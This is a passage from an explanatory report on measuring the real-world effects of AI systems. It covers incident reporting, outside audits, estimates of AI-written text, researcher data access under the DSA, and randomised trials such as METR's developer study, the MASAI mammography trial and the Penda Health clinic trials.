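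Recalls provide a rough test of what the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. For 22 of the 43, the study found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. An evaluator who relied on these two sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. This doesn't prove that half of all dangerous faults go unreported, because a manufacturer may discover a fault before it hurts anyone, and the study matched records by name, which can miss some.

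Low counts are just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices, a lower rate than for other devices that took the same route to market. This could be because AI devices are safer or because their errors are harder to notice.

### Who must report AI incidents

Laws written specifically for AI add some duties, but they cover few systems so far.

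| Law | Start | Who must report | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028, with the Act's other high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services |
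| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that European reports will go to different bodies, which have no mandate to combine them. They also criticise the EU's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would call serious. A wrongful denial by the benefits agency would probably count only if it breached laws that protect fundamental rights.

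Article 72 of the AI Act, which covers monitoring rather than reporting, will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Measure 3.5 of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar provision. Neither specifies a method of analysis, so two companies could comply fully and still produce figures that can't be compared.

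As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else. Rules for particular products, such as crash reporting for automated vehicles, apply separately.

### Mandatory or confidential reporting

In aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots and other staff can report mistakes and near misses in confidence. In the United States, NASA collects the confidential reports for the aviation regulator and removes the names. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person responsible reported it within ten days.

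According to the AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as its model, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own failures. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of confidential reporting. Aviation also has clearer definitions than AI does, and a pilot usually knows when a near miss has occurred, whereas a caseworker may never learn that an AI assistant made a mistake.

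The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have little reason to volunteer bad news. But a mandate works only if someone can detect violations. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $1 million in lawsuits, and an unreported incident has a 5% chance of being discovered. The fine for not reporting would have to be about $20 million for reporting to be cheaper. A fatal crash is hard to hide, so a modest fine may be enough. When only three engineers know about a near miss, a promise of confidentiality is likely to produce more information than the threat of a fine.

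Outsiders can't check confidential reports or use them to put pressure on the company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries became less common after the law required mining companies to tell investors about their safety records. But publication can also punish the wrong companies, since those that search hardest for violations find the most. It would be reasonable to require public reports of deaths, serious injuries and other events that are hard to conceal, and to accept confidential reports of near misses. MITRE is developing a confidential repository for AI incidents. Nobody could calculate a rate from either kind of report unless operators also published how much people use their systems.

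### What a report proves and what a count leaves open

One well-documented report can be enough to justify action. MAUDE contains only two reports about a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely, and both describe emergency alerts that never reached the intended recipients. They show that the failure is possible, so a hospital that uses the platform should test its own alerts without waiting for more reports.

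The explanation in a report also needs checking. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation traced the error to a human analyst rather than the software. Counting more such reports would not have identified the cause.

A count of verified, distinct cases gives a minimum for the number of harms, but evaluators can't use it to set a useful maximum unless they know how likely people are to report. If each harm independently has a 2% chance of being reported, a year without reports can't rule out about 150 harms with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

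To infer a trend in harm from incident reports, evaluators need to know how reporting has changed. Reports per claim for the benefits assistants rose by 50% between the two years. Suppose evaluators check all the successful appeals from both years and find that the share covered by the press rose by a factor of at most 1.2. If the same limit holds for harms that never led to an appeal, harm per claim must have risen by at least 25%, because 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

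## What can outsiders measure without the operator's records?

Outsiders can estimate how widely people use AI from traces in public text, test how a product responds to their own inputs, and collect data or answers from its users. These methods give reasonable evidence of how common AI use is and how a product behaves, but much less evidence of real-world effects. The operator's usage records have the same limitation.

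### Traces in public text

Language models favour certain words, of which "delve" is the best known. Suppose a word occurs in 2% of documents written without AI and in 12% of those written with it. If β is the share of documents written with AI, the word should occur in

observed frequency = (1 − β) × 2% + β × 12%

If researchers now find the word in 5% of documents, then β = (5 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 30%. They don't need to know which documents involved AI. They can count the 5% almost exactly, but they have to estimate the other two numbers. The 2% is the share of documents that would contain the word today if nobody used AI. The 12% depends on which models people use and what they ask for.

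Liang and colleagues estimate that second number by having a model rewrite human texts and counting the words in both versions. They use many words at once. As *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out, the method calculates how probable each sentence x is under the human word frequencies, P(x), and under the AI ones, Q(x). It then picks the β that makes all the observed sentences together most probable, by maximising

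sum over sentences of log((1 − β)P(x) + βQ(x))

Liang and colleagues used this method in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) to estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text of peer reviews at four AI conferences. For papers from early 2024, their estimates ranged from 7% in the Nature group's journals to 17% for computer science preprints. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports that Geng and Trotta got 35% from the same computer science abstracts, and attributes the difference to the choice of prompts and models.

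Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) estimated language model use without artificial samples in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*. They used 14.4 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024, and extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts had been processed with a language model. A set of 222 rarer words gave a minimum of 11.1%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 11.0%. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), raised the minimum to 13.5% for 2024, and to 40% in some groups of papers.

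Vocabulary changes for other reasons too, but the pandemic mostly added content words, such as "remdesivir", whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were style words. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) tested the method on years before chatbots, when it should find no excess. The results ranged from −0.8 to +2.9 points, and the excess for 2026 was 11.4 times the largest pre-chatbot result at the same forecasting distance.

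These minimums can be far below the true share. In the first example the gap is 5 − 2 = 3 points, a tenth of the true share, because most documents written with AI don't contain the word. In the Korean study, the marker a GPT model used most, a word for "in particular", appeared in only 47% of the abstracts it wrote. If AI had written every abstract in the country, an estimate based on that word alone would be below half.

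Holzwarth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the earlier one, therefore used sets of words so large that almost every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. The AI-assisted share is then (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). For the single word "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%, this formula raises the minimum share from 17% to 0.17/0.67 = 25%. Applying the large sets to 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025, the team estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI assistance by December 2025. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of its main text. Among random 255-word passages, the share was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

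*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates the share at 54% for 2025, based on the full text of 207,111 papers. The statistical margin is 8 percentage points either way, but other assumptions about how astronomers would write today without AI could add as much as 26 points. Analyzing more papers would hardly reduce the uncertainty from those assumptions.

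### Why the estimates go out of date

The estimate depends on word frequencies that change over time. The table continues the example and shows what happens if researchers keep using 2% and 12%.

| What has changed | True AI share | Observed frequency | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| AI-assisted texts use the word less (7%, not 12%) | 30% | 3.5% | 15% |
| People pick up the word from AI (4%, not 2%) | 30% | 6.4% | 44% |
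| A group of authors always used the word more (4%) and doesn't use AI | 0% | 4% | 20% |

Authors adapt their wording. "Delve" became less common after it became notorious as a sign of AI writing in early 2024, and Saad and Ting find that the excess of marker words in AI-assisted astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. To account for this, they recalibrate every quarter on 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. This works well if authors who disclose write like those who use a model without disclosing it, which is hard to know because only 0.81% of papers from 2025 contain a disclosure.

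The last row of the table matters for comparisons between countries. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests how much the estimates change when each country and field has its own baseline instead of a common one. Differences in editing can also make these comparisons misleading. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate a share of 28% for UK papers in 2025 and 85% for South Korean papers, but native speakers may be quicker to delete words that sound wrong, and the method can't detect AI use that leaves no trace.

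### Judging single documents

A detector classifies each document, so its errors affect individual authors. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 papers were written with AI help, and a detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 2,100 + 140 = 2,240 papers. Correcting for the detector's sensitivity (70%) and specificity (98%) recovers the true share of AI-assisted papers, (0.224 − 0.02)/(0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 30%. But the correction doesn't show which 140 of the flagged papers were written without AI. A journal can use the estimated share to set its policy, but it shouldn't reject a paper because the detector flagged it.

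Detectors also miss AI-generated text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles, or 2.7%. Fifteen articles disclosed the use of a language model, but the detector flagged only six of them. The other nine may contain little AI text, because the detector flagged an article only if it classified more than 10% of the text as AI-generated. Fifteen articles are also too few to estimate the detector's sensitivity reliably, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%.

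Newer results are higher. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) flagged 19.2% of 12,101 Japanese grant abstracts for the 2026 financial year. *MELD* (2026), which presents a detector of the same name, reports that the flagged share of papers on a large preprint server rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 25.4% in the first seven months of 2026. In some AI-related fields, the detector's scores levelled off or fell in 2026, possibly because models had changed their style. If so, detectors become less reliable as models change, as word lists do.

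All these numbers measure AI use. Papers whose abstracts MELD scores as most AI-like also get lower ratings from reviewers, which could mean either that AI makes papers worse or that people writing weak papers rely on it more.

### Testing the product from outside

An outsider can test how a product behaves by using it, but asking once is rarely enough. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of conversations on some topic, a tester needs 59 separate conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

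For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, most often with the sources. This is strong evidence that these products handled news badly in mid-2025, but the broadcasters chose the questions, so 45% is not the share of bad answers that users receive. If news makes up 2% of what people ask, and 5% of the other answers have problems, the overall share is 0.02 × 45% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.8%. An outside tester has to guess the 2% figure, which the operator knows.

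Auditors test for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for one trait, such as the applicant's name. Suppose an auditor submits 400 pairs to a hiring tool, each with one man's name and one woman's name. Both applicants get the same result in 340 pairs, only the man is invited in 45, and only the woman in 15. The men's invitation rate is therefore higher by (45 − 15)/400 = 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 11.2. Some of the 60 split results may be due to chance, since the tool might treat even two identical applications differently. But chance should favour men and women about equally often, so it is very unlikely to produce a split of 45 to 15.

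In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan varied the names on more than 500 résumés and had three language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. They ran openly available models themselves rather than testing a product that employers had bought. Their result is a good reason to test hiring tools built on such models, but it can't show how many people lost an interview. That number also depends on how many employers use the tools, who applies and whether recruiters follow the ranking.

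Auditors can extend the same idea to products that adapt to the user by creating simulated user accounts. An auditor might set up some accounts as 14-year-olds and others as adults, ask both groups the same questions and compare the answers. Each group needs many accounts because operators constantly test features on random groups of users, so two accounts may get different answers only because they received different versions. A new account also lacks the months of saved conversations that can shape what a chatbot tells a real teenager, and the product may detect that the account is a test.

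### Donated data and surveys

Donated data come from real users. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so they can download their conversations and pass them to researchers. Other volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see. The main weakness is that volunteers are not typical users.

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 20,000 are heavy users. In one month, 10% of the heavy users and 1% of the light users receive a harmful answer, so the true rate across all users is 2.8%. Heavy users are also more willing to donate their data to researchers, and 5% of them do, compared with 1% of light users. The researchers therefore get data from 1,000 heavy users, 100 of whom received a harmful answer, and 800 light users, 8 of whom did. Their raw rate is 108/1,800 = 6%, more than twice the true rate.

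If outsiders know the real sizes of the two groups, they can reweight the donated data and recover the true rate of 2.8%, unless willingness to donate depends on the harm itself. If people who received a harmful answer are half as likely to donate their data, perhaps because the conversation was embarrassing, the reweighted rate drops to about 1.5%, and outsiders couldn't detect the error from the donated data.

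Surveys can reach people who would not share their conversations, but they rely on memory. Suppose 10% of users received a seriously wrong answer last month. Of those users, 60% remember and report it, while 5% of the other users report one by mistake, for instance because it happened two months ago. The survey gives 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.5%, which is close to the true rate even though over 40% of the reports are false. If the true rate then doubles to 20%, the survey result rises only to 16%. A survey can therefore get the level right by luck and still understate the trend. Researchers could measure both forgotten errors and false reports by asking some respondents to donate their records as well.

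Surveys of researchers about their AI use can be compared with estimates based on the text of scientific papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley, in which 84% used AI tools in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a Wiley figure of over 70% for help with writing, and regard it as support for their own estimates. The agreement is encouraging, but the surveys measure a share of researchers and the text studies a share of papers, so the two percentages could match even if one of them is badly wrong. For example, if only 30% of researchers used AI to write, and the five authors of a paper each made that choice independently, AI would have been used to write 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of papers.

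### What the law lets researchers see

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the company for data that are already public. Article 40(4) covers internal data, but a national regulator must first vet the researchers and their project, which has to concern "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, minors or public health.

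Researchers have been able to use their right to internal data since late October 2025, but it has produced very little so far. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller, reports that regulators had still not approved any requests by mid-September. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request for access.

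One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and was refused nearly four months later. The team's account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), says the application failed on five of seven points, including proof of the researchers' status and of their independence from commercial interests. Researchers also have to request data without knowing exactly what a company holds. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but the European Commission doesn't require these to be complete, and Weller called them superficial.

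The Commission found that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests for public data, even though such data should be easier to get. This finding was part of the basis for a €120 million fine. The Commission's decision also established that platforms can't use prices to keep researchers out or contracts to ban automated collection, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that a Berlin court ordered X in February 2026 to open its public data to one organisation until the end of June.

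ChatGPT is the first chatbot to come under these rules. The Commission classed it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Most conversations are private, so public data will be of limited use and researchers will depend on the slower route. Even that route may not cover every conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that it remains unclear whether the rules apply when the chatbot doesn't search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which the rules would then cover.

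Where no such right applies, outsiders depend largely on the company tolerating their work. Terms of service often forbid automated queries and false accounts, so auditors risk a ban or a lawsuit. In 2021 Facebook, citing privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers donate the adverts they saw. Operators also limit how many questions an account can ask, and the version they sell to programmers may lack the instructions and filters of the consumer product. When they withdraw an old model, nobody can repeat the tests run on it.

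The benefits agency's assistant would be even harder to study from outside. It has no public interface, has far too few users for the Digital Services Act to apply, and sends each decision to only one claimant. A welfare charity could ask claimants to donate their letters and have an expert check them. Like the appeals, these letters could document wrongful denials but not show how common they are.

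## How can anyone tell that the AI system caused the change?

The most reliable way is to decide at random who gets the AI system and compare their results with everyone else's. If access wasn't randomised, evaluators need some other group that shows what would probably have happened without the system, and the answer is only as reliable as that comparison. Usage records, outside tests and incident reports usually contain no such comparison.

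### What randomisation does

Suppose the benefits agency lets each office choose whether to use the assistant, and the offices that choose it make fewer mistakes. The reason may be that their managers are better organised. If the agency instead decides by coin toss which offices get the assistant, the decision doesn't depend on how good the manager is. With enough offices, the two groups will then be similar in everything except the assistant, including in ways nobody thought to record. A lender relies on the same principle when it picks at random some applicants it would otherwise reject and approves them.

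In the earlier example of a chatbot that drafts appeals, the operator's records couldn't show how many of the winners would have won anyway. A lottery can. Suppose 2,000 people want the chatbot's help, and a charity draws lots to give it to 1,000 of them. If 180 people win with the chatbot and 150 without it, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/1,000) = 3.3 points

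so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 6 points.

Some people who win access will never use it. If the charity dropped them from the comparison, it would compare motivated users with a mixture of motivated and unmotivated people. Evaluators therefore usually keep everyone in their randomly assigned group. This approach, called intention to treat, measures the effect of access. If only 60% of those with access used the chatbot, an effect of 3 points for access implies an effect of 3/0.6 = 5 points for users, provided access had no effect on people who didn't use it.

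### Choosing what to randomise

Evaluators can randomise people, tasks, whole workplaces or dates. The choice depends mostly on how the AI system's effects could spread.

| Unit | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Person | One person's use hardly affects others | People share the tool or compete with each other |
| Task | A few workers do many separate tasks | Workers avoid tasks they don't want to do without AI |
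| Clinician, clinic or office | Colleagues or patients share the effects | There are too few units for chance to balance them |
| Date | The system must be on or off for everybody | Work moves from one day to another |

A spillover is an effect on people outside the group that received the system. If caseworkers with the assistant pass on what they learn to colleagues without it, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Competition can widen the difference instead. Say 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half get an AI tool that improves their applications. They win 60 of the jobs and the others win 40, so the trial shows success rates of 12% and 8%. If everybody had the tool, there would still be 100 jobs and a success rate of 10%. A trial that randomised whole towns could detect this if people seldom apply for jobs in other towns.

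Larger units cost precision because cases within one unit resemble each other. If each unit contributes m cases, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same unit, then

effective sample = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the agency randomises 20 offices, each with 500 claims, and ρ is 0.02. The 10,000 claims contain only as much information as about 910 independent ones. Doubling the claims per office raises this to about 950, whereas doubling the number of offices raises it to about 1,820.

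### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

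In a randomized trial, programmers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is reasonable evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size uncertain. The unadjusted gap was 34%. Becker and colleagues reduced it because the programmers had estimated how long each task would take before it was randomly assigned, and their estimates were slightly longer for the tasks that ended up in the AI group.

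The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but in the trial AI increased their time by an estimated 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. The gap between what the programmers believed and what the trial found is a strong reason not to treat self-reports as measurements, including those of the 86% of respondents to Anthropic's survey who said AI had sped up their work.

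Screen recordings suggest how programmers spent their time. When AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write instructions, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the recordings the researchers labelled, programmers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI, whether or not they used it.

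The result applies to people who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that AI might speed up work on a small new project or unfamiliar code. The workers also knew which tasks allowed AI, which is hard to avoid in a trial of this kind. They reported their own times, but the recordings provided a check on those reports.

### When people won't work without AI

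METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. For the returning programmers, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new ones, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

Neither result reliably measures what AI did for programmers by then. More people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse.

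If AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on 40 others of equal length, the average saving is 26%. If programmers withhold 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining 80 is 20%. The coin toss still produces a fair comparison for those 80 tasks, but they no longer represent the programmers' work.

Dropping tasks after the coin toss is worse, because it makes the tasks in the two groups different. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

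METR thinks AI likely sped up these programmers by early 2026 and that its estimates of the time saved are probably too low, but it describes the data as only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. One possible remedy is to give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold any back. Another is to randomise programmers instead of tasks, but someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to risk having to work without it for the whole trial.

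### Cancers found between screenings

The Swedish MASAI trial is much larger and has an outcome that the participants couldn't influence by choosing tasks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

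Nobody can count missed cancers on the day of a scan. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these tumours were visible on the earlier scan and others grew afterwards. A slow-growing tumour that causes no symptoms won't appear in the count. But these limits apply to both groups, so the comparison remains fair even though the count includes only some of the cancers the radiologists missed.

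There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AusDoc reports this as a 12% cut, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed only to show that AI wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded because the top of the interval is 18%. This non-inferiority result is valuable because AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

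Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial like this, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply that screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers (roughly 340 compared with 260), but that only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared (about 82 compared with 93). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping the patient. The trial's results don't yet show how many of the additional cancers were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

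### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training treat most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officers' notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. Penda has tested the tool twice, measuring a different kind of outcome each time.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Outside doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%).

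OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis, but the choice of outcome is a more important limitation. The doctors looked for errors in written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes. If a clinician examined a child properly but forgot to record it, a reminder could remove an apparent error without changing the child's care. Doctors who read the same notes agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. Penda had follow-up results for fewer than 40% of patients. Of these, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

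The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients because clinicians could not realistically forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

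After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, plausibly because there were only 103 clinicians and chance had spread the two groups unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585.

Suppose treatment fails for 4% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If three-quarters of the patients treated with AI attend clinic A, but only a quarter of the others do, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with AI and 1.75% without, so a raw comparison would make a helpful tool look harmful. Even so, a result that depends this much on adjusting for clinic is less convincing than one where the raw figures show the same effect.

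Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool didn't significantly reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.6%, before accounting for the precision lost by randomising clinicians. For rarer events such as deaths, they mention more than 100,000 patients.

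The trial did confirm that the notes improved, and reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. They rated about 92% of the red alerts they checked as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%. The result therefore measures the tool's effect as busy clinicians used it, and following every sound alert might have a larger effect.

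WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports on a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her detect an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The case shows that the tool can help, but this conclusion depends on her judgement of what she would have done alone, and the case doesn't show whether distracting alerts caused mistakes in other visits.

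### Comparing changes

Many organisations introduce an AI system gradually without randomising anything. Evaluators can then compare the change in places that have it with the change in places that don't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the agency starts using the assistant in its northern offices in March, while caseworkers continue to decide every claim in the south. Reviews of random samples in both regions find these numbers of wrongful denials per 1,000 claims:

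| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (assistant from March) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| South (no assistant) | 28 | 40 | +12 |

After the assistant was deployed in the north, wrongful denials there rose by 6 per 1,000 claims, to 36. They rose by 12 in the south, which had no assistant, perhaps because a complicated new rule took effect in both regions. If the north would have had the same rise without the assistant, its rate would have reached 42, so the assistant's estimated effect is 36 − 42 = −6, or 6 fewer wrongful denials per 1,000 claims. A before-and-after comparison in the north alone would suggest that the assistant caused 6 more.

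This relies on the parallel-trends assumption that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Chowdhury notes in *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design* that evaluators can often verify this assumption only in part. They can check whether the regions moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have continued to do so. Why the agency chose certain offices to go first also matters. If it chose the offices that had the worst month, some of them were merely unlucky and would have improved anyway.

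"Parallel" can also mean either an equal rise in number or an equal percentage rise. Suppose the north had started at 60 wrongful denials and the south had gone from 30 to 40. Without the assistant, the north would have reached 70 under the first assumption and 80 under the second. If it actually reached 75, the assistant added five wrongful denials under the first assumption but prevented five under the second. The method is safer when the groups start from similar levels.

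Staggered introduction, in which offices start at different dates, provides more comparisons but can also mislead evaluators. Suppose the first offices make 4 fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims when they start in January, and another 3 fewer between May and July as staff learn to use the assistant. A second group starts in June and immediately makes 4 fewer. If evaluators compare it with the first group between May and July, the assistant appears to prevent only 4 − 3 = 1 mistake per 1,000 claims. They should compare it with offices that haven't started yet.

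*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is an influential early study of this kind that first circulated in 2023. A software company had given different customer-support agents access to an AI assistant at different times. The researchers estimated that the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among less experienced agents. They studied an early language model in one company, so their result is better evidence that such effects are possible than of what current systems do.

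### Bans, outages and before-and-after studies

Sometimes an AI system becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to the work people use it for. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because it can separate users from non-users in a way neither group chose. They could compare the change in Italian workers' output with the change in workers' output in a similar country. If some Italians kept using ChatGPT despite the block, the comparison would understate its effect.

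Outages happen more often, but an outage may only delay work. Suppose caseworkers decide 60 claims an hour with the assistant and 40 without it. A three-hour failure leaves them 60 claims behind. If they catch up on 45 that evening, the lasting loss is 15, and an evaluator who looked only at those three hours would overstate the loss fourfold. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, so the right comparison is with equally busy hours when the assistant was working.

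Both kinds of interruption measure the effect of suddenly losing a tool people are used to, which can be much worse than never having had it. One programmer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at colonoscopy after they began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a warning about reliance on AI. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of these before the tool arrived and in 22% afterwards. The confidence interval for the drop was roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

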